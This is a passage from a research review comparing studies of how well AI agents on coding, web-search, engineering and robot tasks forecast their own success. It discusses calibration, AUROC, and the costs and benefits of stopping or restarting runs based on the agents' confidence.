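| | 75% | 0.53 | 47% | 0.19 |
| | After | 0.58 | 73% | 0.42 |
| | After, finding bugs | 0.55 | 61% | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Before | 0.53 | 99% | 0.77 |
| | 25% | 0.49 | 87% | 0.65 |
| | 50% | 0.64 | 80% | 0.58 |
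| | 75% | 0.64 | 67% | 0.54 |
| | After | 0.51 | 77% | 0.66 |
| | After, finding bugs | 0.57 | 62% | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Before | 0.64 | 64% | 0.38 |
| | 25% | 0.62 | 58% | 0.31 |
| | 50% | 0.52 | 37% | 0.19 |
| | 75% | 0.52 | 17% | 0.21 |
| | After | 0.55 | 61% | 0.37 |
| | After, finding bugs | 0.64 | 47% | 0.24 |

The forecasts were poor before, during and after the work. After the work, the GPT forecaster gave patches an average 73% chance of passing, but only 35% passed. Gemini's advance forecasts averaged 99%, so they could barely distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed runs were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful runs were below 30%.

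The agents' stated probabilities were less accurate than answering 50% every time, which would have given a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). Across estimates made before the work, after it, and after a search for bugs, the scores ranged from 0.26 for Claude to 0.77 for Gemini. Always stating the model's own success rate would have scored 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude.

### Does seeing the patch help?

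For all three models, the forecaster ranked tasks slightly better before the work than after it: 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT, 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude, and 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini. None of these differences is statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for Claude runs from 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and from 0.42 to 0.67 after it. Kaddour and colleagues regard the agreement between the three models as suggestive, but if timing made no difference, three independent results would still all point the same way a quarter of the time. These results aren't fully independent either, because the models attempted the same 100 tasks.

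Kaddour and colleagues write in the full paper that asking before the work "tends to" discriminate better, but their conference abstract omits "tends to". The data support the more modest claim that reading the finished patch brought no detectable improvement.

Even that is surprising, because the later forecaster has all the earlier one's information and can also see the patch. The earlier forecaster can rank tasks by difficulty but can't know how this attempt will go, so a good reviewer of the patch should have a clear advantage.

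Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch anchors the reviewer, who judges whether the code looks reasonable and stops thinking about what makes the task hard. In their example, the task was to add support for a new dark-mode policy to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success. The biggest risk it saw was needing to know the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the browser's underlying software, without an outside reference. After seeing the patch, the forecaster gave 82% and wrote that the "logic seems sound", but the patch failed. Any patch would have had to name that setting, and a reviewer can't tell from the code alone whether the name was a guess.

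This is only one case, and the averages don't show that patches generally raise confidence. From "before" to "after", the mean forecast rose by three points for GPT but fell by three for Claude and by 22 for Gemini. If anchoring explains the results, it must work more selectively, by making failed patches look about as good as successful ones. The bug-finding condition offers some support for this, since directing attention to flaws brought AUROC back up to 0.64 for Claude and up to 0.57 for Gemini, though it didn't raise it for GPT.

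Taking the higher of the forecasts made before and after the work gave the best AUROC for GPT, 0.68, and one slightly better than either forecast alone for Claude, 0.65. But it also gave the worst calibration. Taking the lower of the two reduced ECE (for GPT, from 0.42 with the forecast made after the work to 0.32) but didn't improve the ranking. The better rule therefore depends on whether an evaluator wants to choose between tasks or get believable percentages.

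### Doubt that doesn't separate success from failure

Between the 25% and 75% checkpoints of the run, the mean forecast chance of success fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini, and from 58% to 17% for Claude. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet". It occurred in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's.

Average confidence in successful and failed runs stayed within five points of each other throughout, so falling confidence was little help in deciding which runs to stop early. Claude's confidence fell more in runs that succeeded (46 points) than in runs that failed (38 points). Stopping the runs with the steepest falls would have ended slightly more than a proportional share of the successful ones.

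Yet ECE improved, falling from 0.32 to 0.19 for GPT and from 0.31 to 0.21 for Claude, because forecasts that had been much too high moved towards the success rate. AUROC stayed near 0.53 for GPT and dropped from 0.62 to 0.52 for Claude. Kaddour and colleagues say the bug-finding prompt achieved the best calibration, but GPT and Claude had lower ECEs three quarters of the way through the run than with that prompt, even though their forecasts at that stage barely distinguished successes from failures. Claude's forecasts at that stage were ten points too low on average, while forecasts were overconfident everywhere else.

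Gemini is a partial exception to the finding that agents' doubts did not help predict success. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 between the first two checkpoints and then stayed there. With only 22 successes, the rise could be due to chance, and the size of the fall in confidence was not significantly related to the outcome.

### What the bug-finding prompt added

The ordinary review prompt asks whether the patch is correct. The alternative prompt tells the forecaster that its job is to find problems, such as edge cases and gaps, before asking for a probability. It lowered expected calibration error (ECE) for all three models, including from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT. It also reduced the share of failed patches given a forecast of 70% or more, from 72% to 45%.

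On hard tasks, any change that lowers all the numbers will improve calibration. So Kaddour and colleagues compared how much the prompt lowered forecasts for patches that passed and for patches that failed:

| Model | Drop for passing patches | Drop for failing patches | AUROC, ordinary → bug-finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 → 0.57 |
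| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 → 0.64 |

For GPT, the prompt only made every forecast more pessimistic. Kaddour and colleagues got better results by keeping the prompt unchanged and applying Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts stated forecasts into success rates. This lowered ECE to 0.01 and left AUROC unchanged at 0.58.

For Gemini and Claude, the forecasts fell more for incorrect patches than for correct ones. We would expect this if the forecasts reflected real information about the patches, but the differences are not significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09). The bug-finding agents also took 23 steps per patch instead of 13 and cost $0.52 instead of $0.23. If their forecasts did improve, the extra reading may have helped as much as the focus on finding bugs.

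The bug-finding prompt helped in one case, a patch for the library catalogue Open Library that added a missing identifier to a list of fields to fetch. The ordinary reviewer judged the change small and sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer followed the data further, found that a later function would leave the field out of the result, and gave it 25%, and the patch did fail. But in the authentication example, the bug-finding reviewer still gave the failed patch 85%, only seven points less than the ordinary reviewer.

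### Why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other

Claude models grew more confident during the work in Barkan's experiment and less confident in Kaddour's. Both shifts are errors, because the average true chance of success over a fixed set of runs stays the same. But they need different explanations, and the studies differ in several ways.

A comparison within Kaddour's results suggests that the way of asking affects the forecast. The Claude forecaster gave an average chance of success of 17% three quarters of the way through the work, and 61% once the patch was complete. The last quarter of the work can't have raised the average true chance at all, but the prompt and the material did change. During the run, the forecaster is asked whether the approach is sound and whether there are signs of confusion, and it reads a record full of false starts. Afterward, it sees a tidy patch and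 is asked whether the patch is correct.

The bug-finding condition gives a rough estimate of the effect of wording alone, because it uses the same patch at the same moment. It lowered the average forecast by 12 to 15 points, which is a large drop but far less than 44, so the material the forecaster reads probably matters too. A forecaster reading an unfinished run may mistake incomplete work for failing work.

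Barkan's agents had a different prompt, which gave the number of calls used and didn't mention confusion. Their earlier forecasts also stayed in the conversation. The agents may have raised their last forecast slightly whenever a command worked, which would make them more confident in almost every run, whether or not they were close to a fix. This is a guess, but it fits the slow rise in confidence on tasks that the Sonnet models failed.

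Another possible cause is that Barkan's agents were judging their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for SWE-bench problems and then rate their correctness from 0 to 10. When a model rated its patch in a new conversation, as if a user had supplied it, the ratings separated passing from failing patches with an AUROC of 0.99. AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in the conversation where it had written it, and to 0.89 when it gave the rating in the same reply as the patch, mostly because incorrect patches received higher ratings. The drop depended on the patch appearing in the model's own part of the conversation, and telling the model that it was the author had little effect by itself.

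*Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that this effect is always large. On SWE-bench Verified, it compares the confidence a model stated at the end of its own work with the score the same model gave when called a second time to reread and judge that work.

| Model | AUROC, own confidence | AUROC, same model as judge | ECE, own confidence | ECE, same model as judge |
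|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.698 | 0.743 | 0.501 | 0.450 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.826 | 0.833 | 0.183 | 0.161 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.763 | 0.781 | 0.144 | 0.187 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.109 | 0.127 |

The judge ranked patches a little better for three models and equally well for Claude. It was better calibrated for the two Gemini models and worse for the other two. In this experiment, each model produced its patch in a single call, so it had no long history of its own decisions that could bias its assessment. An agent that has worked on one approach for 50 steps might judge that approach less impartially.

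Kaddour and colleagues tested on 25 tasks whether forecasters favor their own model's patches. The GPT forecaster gave GPT's patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, which they read as self-preference. But the Gemini forecaster gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%, so both forecasters rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher. GPT did succeed more often on the full set of tasks, so at least part of the apparent self-preference may be a correct judgment of quality. Both forecasters were overconfident about both sets of patches.

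Differences between the models could also explain the disagreement. No model appears in both studies. Barkan's results showing Claude's confidence rising come from Sonnet models up to version 4.5, while Kaddour and colleagues used Opus 4.5. The companies' models don't behave consistently either, since GPT-4o also lost confidence in Barkan's experiment. The tasks differ in difficulty, and the studies measure progress differently. One counts tool calls, and the other uses the share of the completed run, which can't be known until the run ends.

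The prompt and the material are the explanations with the most direct support, because a single model's forecasts vary so widely within one study. Self-judgment probably also raises confidence in some settings. A cleaner experiment would save a run at one step, then ask the same question, in the same words, of the working agent in one branch and a fresh copy in another.

### Evidence from newer models

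The models in both studies are now about a year old or older, and newer ones complete many more of the same tasks, which by itself makes them look better calibrated. In Zhang's experiment, success on SWE-bench Verified rose from 31% with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 58% with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the ECE of the model's own confidence fell from 0.50 to 0.18. If the newer model had stated the same overconfident numbers as the older one, the 27-point rise in success could have accounted for most of the fall in ECE. The rise in AUROC, from 0.70 to 0.83, is better evidence of improved judgment, because AUROC doesn't depend on how high the forecasts are overall.

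The same caution applies when a model seems modest. *your agents are not time aware*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes agents that rebuilt programs and then estimated their own scores on tests they couldn't see. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by about 20% on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol also scored itself too high, whereas Claude Opus 5 usually scored itself too low. But Opus 5 passed 96.8% of the tests, so it had little room to overrate itself. When it did badly, on the source code of the PHP language, it guessed around 70, as Sol did, but the two runs actually scored 7 and 14.5. A reader of the post pointed out that the older models gave their scores in the same turn as the work and the newer ones in a separate turn, and that a follow-up question may itself suggest the work was not good.

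Late-2026 models reviewing code show the same difference between being strict and being right that appeared with the bug-finding prompt. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), reviewers accept or reject pieces of code, some correct and some wrong:

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Equivalent AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.58 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 0.53 |
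| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.52 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.51 |

The last column treats each verdict as a forecast with only two possible values. GPT-6 Astra accepts much less wrong code than Opus 5.5, but it rejects correct code almost as often as wrong code, so its verdicts carry almost no information. Opus 5.5 is the better judge even though it accepts most of the wrong code. A reviewer that could express degrees of doubt might rank the code better than one limited to yes or no.

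Success on long tasks is still uncertain enough to be worth forecasting. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), agents build on their own code over a series of steps. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded on 17.8% of its attempts and solved 24.6% of the tasks at least once. For Gemini 4 Argon the figures were 10.1% and 27.5%, so it failed many tasks that it solved on other attempts. A forecast made before the work can't predict which of those attempts will succeed, however well the model knows its own abilities. Hathidara trained an agent to forecast its results in a text-based game and found a related limit. The agent learned to recognize earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts would fail.

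The run provides much better evidence. In *Multi-step SWE*, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step and only 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. A forecaster that knew whether the previous step had passed could therefore improve its forecast considerably during the run. A coding agent usually has to judge whether a step passed from its own tests, which may be wrong in the same way as its code.

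## When late confidence is informative and when it is not

The outcome of a run can be settled before the agent can see it. For example, a coding agent that has finished a patch can't run the hidden tests. A search agent that has found a person matching every clue in a question can better judge whether it succeeded, because it can read the evidence that its answer is right.

The truthful forecaster in the earlier calculations always knew the true chance $q_t$. A real agent's best forecast, $r_t$, is the average of $q_t$ over all the runs it can't tell apart, so its best expected Brier score has two parts:

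$$E[r_t(1-r_t)] = \underbrace{E[q_t(1-q_t)]}_{\text{not yet settled}} + \underbrace{E[(q_t-r_t)^2]}_{\text{not visible to the agent}}$$

The first part shrinks as the run goes on, but the second can grow by as much. Suppose 40% of an agent's patches pass and nothing distinguishes the tasks beforehand. Before the work, every run has a true chance of 0.4, so the first part is 0.24 and the second is zero. Once the patches are finished, every true chance is 0 or 1, so the first part is zero. But if the agent can't tell good patches from bad ones, its best forecast is still 0.4 for every patch, so the second part is now 0.24 and the agent's best score hasn't improved.

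Suppose the agent writes its own tests, which 90% of the good patches and 50% of the bad ones pass. Its best forecast is about 55% for patches that pass these tests and 12% for the rest, which gives a score of 0.20. If its tests matched the hidden tests exactly, the score would be 0. We should therefore expect late confidence to be most informative when the agent can check its result against something close to what the grader will use.

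### Search agents halfway and at the end

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, measured how informative confidence was at each stage of a search. Their agents could query Google and open web pages, with a limit of 80 tool calls. The questions came from three benchmarks:

- BrowseComp, whose answers are hard to find on the web (200 questions, 32% answered correctly)
- BrowseComp-zh, its Chinese counterpart (289 questions, 50%)
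- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects (157 text-only questions, 34%)

Five open-weight models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, attempted each question eight times. At every step, the agent stated its confidence from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues also computed four measures from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. They divided each run of at least 11 steps into tenths and calculated how well each signal separated successes from failures at each point.

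At the end of the run, stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.85 across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Halfway through, no signal averaged above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all of them were still below 0.70. Using the lowest confidence stated so far raised the halfway figure only to 0.62. Classifiers that combined all five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

The table gives the AUROC of stated confidence for each model, averaged over the three search benchmarks. It also includes results for three models on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands.

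| Model | Tasks | 20% | 50% | 70% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Search | 0.533 | 0.583 | 0.532 | 0.855 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Search | 0.561 | 0.585 | 0.593 | 0.851 |
| GLM-4.7 | Search | 0.576 | 0.594 | 0.625 | 0.852 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Search | 0.564 | 0.561 | 0.567 | 0.876 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Search | 0.645 | 0.671 | 0.647 | 0.820 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Command line | 0.674 | 0.655 | 0.710 | 0.851 |
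| Qwen3.5-122B | Command line | 0.760 | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0.866 |
| GLM-4.7 | Command line | 0.660 | 0.717 | 0.716 | 0.789 |

The search agents' final confidence ranked answers well but was poorly calibrated. Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, while 31% of the runs succeeded. At the end, average confidence was still 65%, and ECE had fallen only from 0.46 to 0.34. A user could rely on the final number to choose between answers, but not as the probability of success.

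The final AUROC also varied by benchmark, averaging 0.89 on BrowseComp, 0.85 on BrowseComp-zh and 0.79 on Humanity's Last Exam across the five models. The reason may be how easily the agent can see whether its answer is right. A BrowseComp answer has to match several clues, and the agent can look up each of them. For a hard mathematics question, there may be no web page that confirms the answer. This is a guess, since the benchmarks differ in other ways too.

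Confidence at the end of a run isn't always this informative. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, tested earlier models in a different agent framework. On Humanity's Last Exam, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.74 to 0.86 for Li's five models. Confidence computed from word probabilities in the last step was weak in both studies. In Zhang's, its AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.70 on four benchmarks, including GAIA, a set of tasks that require planning and tools. A simple model trained on 48 features of the word probabilities from the whole run did somewhat better. Its AUROC was 0.75 on short factual questions, the easiest of these benchmarks to rank, and 0.64 on Humanity's Last Exam.

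### What the agents were asked

The wording of the question weakens Li's evidence about the middle of the run. In the main experiment, the agent rated how likely its next search or page visit was to turn up relevant information. That rating is closer to confidence in a single step than to confidence that the run will eventually succeed, which is the target Hathidara argues for.

Li and colleagues also tried two other prompts with one model on the two BrowseComp sets and found the same late jump. Both prompts mentioned the right final answer but asked for the chance of reaching it by continuing along the current path. An agent that expects to drop its current path and find a better one could truthfully answer 20% to that question while giving the whole run an 80% chance of success.

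The low AUROC halfway through is good evidence that confidence in the current path predicts the outcome poorly. It is weaker evidence that agents can't forecast the outcome at that point, because none of the three prompts asked how likely the run was to succeed, whatever path the agent took.

### Changing direction during a search

Li and colleagues attribute the late jump to "path switching", in which an agent abandons its current line of search and tries another. Early confidence then refers to a line of search that may be unrelated to the final answer.

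One question asked for a headmaster of the 1940s to 1960s who taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s. The agent first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors (70% confidence), then tried almost the same search again (65%). Next it searched for headmasters whose students had won a Nobel Prize (60%), and then it combined the two clues (55%). The combined search led it to the Wikipedia page of Francis L. Bartels, and its confidence rose to 85%, 90% and 95% as it confirmed that he was the answer. Its confidence was lowest on the search that led to the answer, so a monitor that stopped any run below 60% would have ended this one just before the agent found Bartels.

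To count switches, Li and colleagues searched the runs for 24 patterns of wording, such as "let me try a different approach". They compared the results with human labels on 200 runs. Almost every step the patterns flagged was a real switch, but the patterns missed about a quarter of the real switches. Even so, the search found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, 70% of BrowseComp-zh runs and 37% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam. The average BrowseComp run had 8.5 switches.

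They then lined up the runs at the last detected switch. In the five steps before the switch, the rank correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15 for every model and benchmark. Five steps after it, the correlation had reached 0.3 to 0.5.

Difficulty could produce this pattern if hard questions both cause more switching and make confidence less informative. Li and colleagues checked this by grouping BrowseComp questions by how often GLM-4.7 answered them correctly. AUROC rose in all three groups between one step before the last switch and five steps after it, from 0.49 to 0.74 on hard questions, from 0.54 to 0.82 on medium ones and from 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones. Difficulty therefore can't explain the whole rise.

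Confidence may be more informative after the last switch because those steps are closer to the end of the run, when the agent is more likely to have a candidate answer it can check. The last switch can also be identified only in hindsight, and often the agent stops switching because it has found something. To separate the effect of lateness from that of switching, one could compare these runs with others that had got equally far without a recent switch. The results on Humanity's Last Exam are another reason for caution, because agents switched much less often there, yet their confidence was also a poor guide until near the end.

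Li and colleagues expected early confidence to be more informative when actions have lasting effects. A search agent can drop a line of search without consequence, but an agent that has changed files must build on those changes or undo them. The command-line results in the table fit this prediction, and the patterns detected switches in only 50% of those runs, with an average of 2.1.

Another possible reason is that commands return output, which lets the agent see whether something worked. But early confidence isn't always informative on coding tasks. Kaddour's forecasters, which couldn't run anything, did little better than chance halfway through the task for two of the three models.

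The runs also contained early evidence of failure that the agents' stated confidence didn't reflect. Li and colleagues had GLM-5.1 read unfinished BrowseComp runs by GLM-4.7 and look for signs of trouble, such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through the runs, GLM-5.1's assessments had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. At the end, GLM-4.7's confidence was the better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.81 for GLM-5.1's assessments. This was a single test with one pair of models, and GLM-5.1 was the newer of the two.

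### Restarting after the end or intervening earlier

Li and colleagues next compared two existing methods for acting on low confidence, using two models on the three search benchmarks. One method, AUQ, checks the agent's confidence at every step. If it falls below 80%, the agent pauses to reflect and make a new plan within the same run. The other, BrowseConf-Neg, lets the agent finish. If its final confidence is below 90%, the agent restarts the question with a note that its previous answer was probably wrong. It gets at most ten attempts, including the first.

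Restarting produced more correct answers than reflecting in a similar number of steps, for both models and on all three benchmarks. The accuracy of restarting kept rising with each extra attempt. Li and colleagues therefore recommend using final confidence to decide whether to restart a search.

That advice is reasonable for search agents, but the experiment doesn't show that waiting is better in general, because the two methods differ in more than timing. One asks the agent to rethink a run it has already committed to, while the other starts a new run and rules out a wrong answer. The reflecting method also relied on a signal that was barely better than chance. Abandoning doubtful runs halfway and starting new ones would isolate the effect of timing, especially with a better early signal such as the separate monitor's.

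### Forecasting a score on hidden cases

Engineering work is harder for an agent to check than the answer to a question. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or speeding up a database, with 4 to 18 hours for each. Agents can usually test their work on provided cases, but hidden cases decide their score. A score of 0 means the work is no better than the starting solution, and 100 means it matches an estimate of the best achievable result. Agents therefore forecast their score rather than their chance of success.

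After each run, the same model read the instructions and the run's log, then forecast the run's scores on the provided and the hidden cases. It did this in one call, without tools. It was told about the difference between the two sets of cases and asked for the main risk. By then, the agent could no longer change the outcome.

Each of the fourteen models overestimated its hidden score on average, by amounts ranging from 13 points for Beam 1.0 to 40 points for Gemini 4 Argon, with a mean of 21. Each model also gave a range that should have contained the hidden score 80% of the time. The score fell inside the range in 55% of runs and below it in 44%.

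Forecasts of the visible scores were much better. On 14 tasks, they came within 5 points of the actual scores on the provided cases. The agents expected their hidden scores on those tasks to be only 7 points lower than the visible ones, but they were 20 points lower. Their error on these tasks therefore came mainly from underestimating that drop. Cole and colleagues selected the 14 tasks after seeing the results, so these tasks don't show how well agents forecast visible scores in general.

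The errors were largest where the hidden cases differed most from the provided ones. In one task, agents had to detect faults in bearings on machines that were absent from the provided data. In another, they had to fill gaps left by clouds in satellite images of new regions. The agents scored 67 to 70 points higher on the provided cases than on the hidden ones. They expected a drop of only 15 to 18 points and forecast hidden scores of 75 to 82, when the actual scores were 24 to 33.

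In about half of all runs, the agent had named a risk that its work wouldn't carry over to new cases, but the forecasts for those runs were just as inflated as the others. Extra checking didn't help much either. Cole and colleagues gave finished runs on two tasks another hour, and told some of the agents to keep the original unless a change did better on the provided cases. These agents left their work unchanged more often (18% vs. 3%), but they scored no better. When an extra hour made the work worse, the score on the provided cases had usually held steady or risen, so more tests of the same kind would not have revealed a weakness that showed up only on new cases.

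Inflated forecasts can still be useful for choosing between attempts. Each model made eight attempts at every task, and a perfect choice in hindsight would have beaten a random one by about 12 points on average. Picking the attempt with the highest forecast recovered 41% of that gain, and picking by the visible score, which is the score on the provided cases, recovered 50%. Both methods therefore gained roughly five or six points. A user who can compute the visible scores has little reason to ask for a forecast too, but a forecast is a fair substitute on tasks where the agent can't compute them. Visible scores were least helpful where they were most inflated. In the bearing task, every attempt scored perfectly on the provided data, so those scores couldn't rank the attempts.

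Agents can also underestimate their work when they can't see the result. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports that in the program-rebuilding runs discussed earlier, Claude Opus 5 gave itself 86% on two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol instead overestimated its work, giving itself scores in the mid-90s on several runs that scored below 50%.

### Robots and simulated homes

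An agent with a camera can look at what it has done, which might make it easier for the agent to judge whether it succeeded. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight models that control a body in simulated homes. Each model attempted 100 tasks, such as washing its face and then eating bread. Before it started and at every step, the model forecast which of the task's requirements it would meet, and afterwards it judged which ones it had met. With each judgment it gave its confidence that the list was exactly right.

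All eight models were more accurate when judging their work afterwards than when forecasting it beforehand. But they generally still overestimated how much they had completed, and the expected calibration error (ECE) of their final confidence ranged from 9% to 35%. Confidence rose along with accuracy, so many of the models remained overconfident.

Confidence separated right judgments from wrong ones only slightly better after the task than before it. The average AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.80, but it fell for three of the eight models. These figures aren't directly comparable with the AUROCs for search agents, because a model that correctly predicts its own failure counts as right here. High confidence can therefore go with a failed task.

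The models' estimates of how much they had *already* done became less reliable as the task went on. Late in the run, the models overestimated their progress by 11 to 22 percentage points. Yang and colleagues suggest that progress is easy to judge at first because almost nothing is done yet, but that later the agent has to work out which actions succeeded and whether earlier results still hold.

The simulator made this harder by sometimes causing an action to fail, or undoing earlier progress, without an error message. In one run, it made the agent drop the bread it was supposed to eat. The model inferred from its empty hand that it had finished eating and reported progress with 88% confidence, even though the bread was in plain view on the floor and the agent's hunger reading hadn't changed. Whether a model recognizes an outcome therefore depends on how it uses the evidence as well as on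 what evidence it has.

In robot control, confidence can be most reliable in the middle of a task. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. These models don't output forecasts, so Zollo and Zemel took the probability a model assigned to its chosen movement, averaged over the parts of the movement command, and tested it as an estimate of the chance that the whole task would succeed.

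OpenVLA, one such model, attempted three groups of simulated tasks with 500 trials each, and a compressed version of it repeated the tests. In all six settings, ECE and the Brier score improved sharply until about halfway through the task, then levelled off or worsened, in some cases almost to where they had started. The gap in average confidence between successful and failed trials also tended to be widest around halfway. A second model, UniVLA, showed a similar rise and decline.

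The decline near the end probably comes from using confidence in the next movement as a substitute for a forecast of success. A robot that has knocked over a bottle may have no chance of completing its task but still have high confidence in its next arm movement. A direct forecast of success could fall to zero at that point, so these results don't show that stated forecasts get worse late in a task.

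Averaging the model's confidence over all the steps so far improved the Brier score throughout the task and helped separate successes from failures, but it generally made ECE worse. Some trials, nearly all of which failed, had lower average confidence than the others, but that confidence was still far too high.

### What an early warning is worth

An early forecast can let the user stop the agent and avoid the remaining work, even if the forecast is not very accurate. By the end, the work is already done, but a forecast can still help the user decide whether to accept the result, reject it or start again.

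Suppose a full attempt costs $C$, succeeds with probability $p$, and produces something worth $V$ if it succeeds. The task is worth attempting only if $pV > C$. Partway through, a share $s$ of the cost still lies ahead, and a warning lowers the chance of success to $p_w$. Stopping makes sense if the rest of the work costs more than it is likely to return, that is, if $p_wV < sC$. For a task that was worth starting, both conditions can hold only if

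$$p_w < s\,p$$

If half the cost of a run remains at the midpoint, stopping a run that was worth starting can be justified only if its chance of success has fallen by more than half. In Li's search experiments, 38% of attempts succeeded on average, so the chance would have to fall below 19%. When the agent's confidence was below 80% at the midpoint, about 32% of runs still succeeded, so that warning is too weak to justify stopping. This would be true even if 70% of the cost came in the second half, which would raise the limit to 27%.

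The same warning could be useful if it came earlier. After a tenth of the work, the limit is 0.9 × 38%, or about 34%, so a fall to 32% could justify stopping an attempt that was barely worth making. At the end, $s$ is zero, so even an accurate warning can't save anything.

The next table applies Li's results to 100 attempts that cost $1 each and assumes that costs build up evenly. The figures are approximate because they combine averages from 15 settings.

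| Policy | Spent | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Cost per right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | $100 | 38 | 62 | $2.63 |
| Stop halfway if confidence is below 80% | $72 | 20 | 24 | $3.60 |
| Reject at the end if confidence is below 90% | $100 | 32 | 15 | $3.16 |

Stopping halfway saves $28 but loses 18 right answers, which makes each remaining right answer more expensive. Rejecting doubtful answers at the end saves no money on these attempts and loses six right answers, but it removes 47 wrong ones, raising the share of accepted answers that are right from 38% to 68%. Rejecting them is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does at least about 14% as much harm as a right answer does good. If wrong answers are harmless, perhaps because the user can spot them immediately, rejecting doubtful answers loses right ones for no benefit.

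Restarting after a rejection is worthwhile only if another attempt has a good enough chance of success. If a question is beyond the agent, its second attempt will probably fail too. On long engineering tasks, extra attempts also take time that one long attempt could have used. Cole and colleagues compared one full-length run with two half-length runs on five tasks, submitting whichever short run did better on the provided cases. The full-length run scored 5.7 points higher on average than the submitted short run. Halving the time lowered the score by 9.7 points, and choosing the better short run recovered only 4.0 of them.

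A run can cause damage as well as use up money. If a robot breaks something, a correct forecast afterwards won't repair it. Zollo and Zemel illustrate a compromise with a robot that has to put a wine bottle on a rack. Their rule stops the robot only if its confidence is among the lowest 10% for that stage of the task and its arm is close to touching something, so it can continue with low confidence while it is clear of objects.

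In one trial, this rule could have stopped the robot before it knocked the bottle over. In another, confidence started below the limit but recovered while the arm was still clear, and the robot succeeded. But the rule also made mistakes. In a third trial, it would have stopped a robot that was about to complete its task.

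## Separating foresight from position in the run

Evaluators often collect a forecast at every step of every run, label each forecast with the outcome of its run, and compute a single pooled score. An agent can score well just by tracking how long it has been working, because failed runs are often longer than successful ones.

Suppose half of an agent's runs succeed in exactly 10 steps, and the other half fail at step 30, when the budget runs out. The agent forecasts a 90% chance of success at step 1 and lowers its forecast by one percentage point at each later step, however its work is going. The pooled AUROC is the probability that a random step from the successful runs has a higher forecast than a random step from the failed runs, with ties counted as half. Two times in three, the failed run's step comes after step 10 and so has the lower forecast. Otherwise both steps fall within the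 first ten, and either is equally likely to have the higher forecast. The pooled AUROC is therefore 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 0.83. But at any one of the first ten steps, every run has the same forecast, so the AUROC at that step is 0.5.

The step number helps predict whether a run will succeed. In this example, any run that reaches step 11 will fail, so a truthful forecast would drop to zero at that step. But anyone can count steps, so the agent's forecast is worth asking for only if it adds information beyond the step count.

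*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar et al., 2025) found that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones for all three coding agents it studied. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) found the same for all 19 of its agents, with gaps of 14% to 112%. This is partly because every agent takes more steps on hard tasks, which it is also more likely to fail. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task, the successful agents took more steps on average than those that failed (44.0 against 39.6).

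How well a step count predicts failure depends on which runs the evaluator compares. In *DeployBench* (2026), where agents set up research software, DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 58.7 steps per task and did worse than GPT-5.3-Codex, which took 44.5.

### Four ways to compare the same forecasts

Hathidara designed an evaluation to address this problem. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, worked in ALFWorld, a simulated household that it explored by reading descriptions and choosing text commands. It had up to 30 steps per run. After choosing each action, it stated its confidence that the whole run would succeed.

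A forecast can rank runs correctly because the task is easy, because this attempt is going well, or because of how far the run has got. Hathidara separates these reasons with four AUROC measures, which differ only in the forecasts they compare:

- Pooled AUROC compares any forecast from a successful run with any forecast from a failed one, so all three reasons can raise it.
- Between-task AUROC first replaces each forecast with the average for its task, which leaves only differences between tasks.
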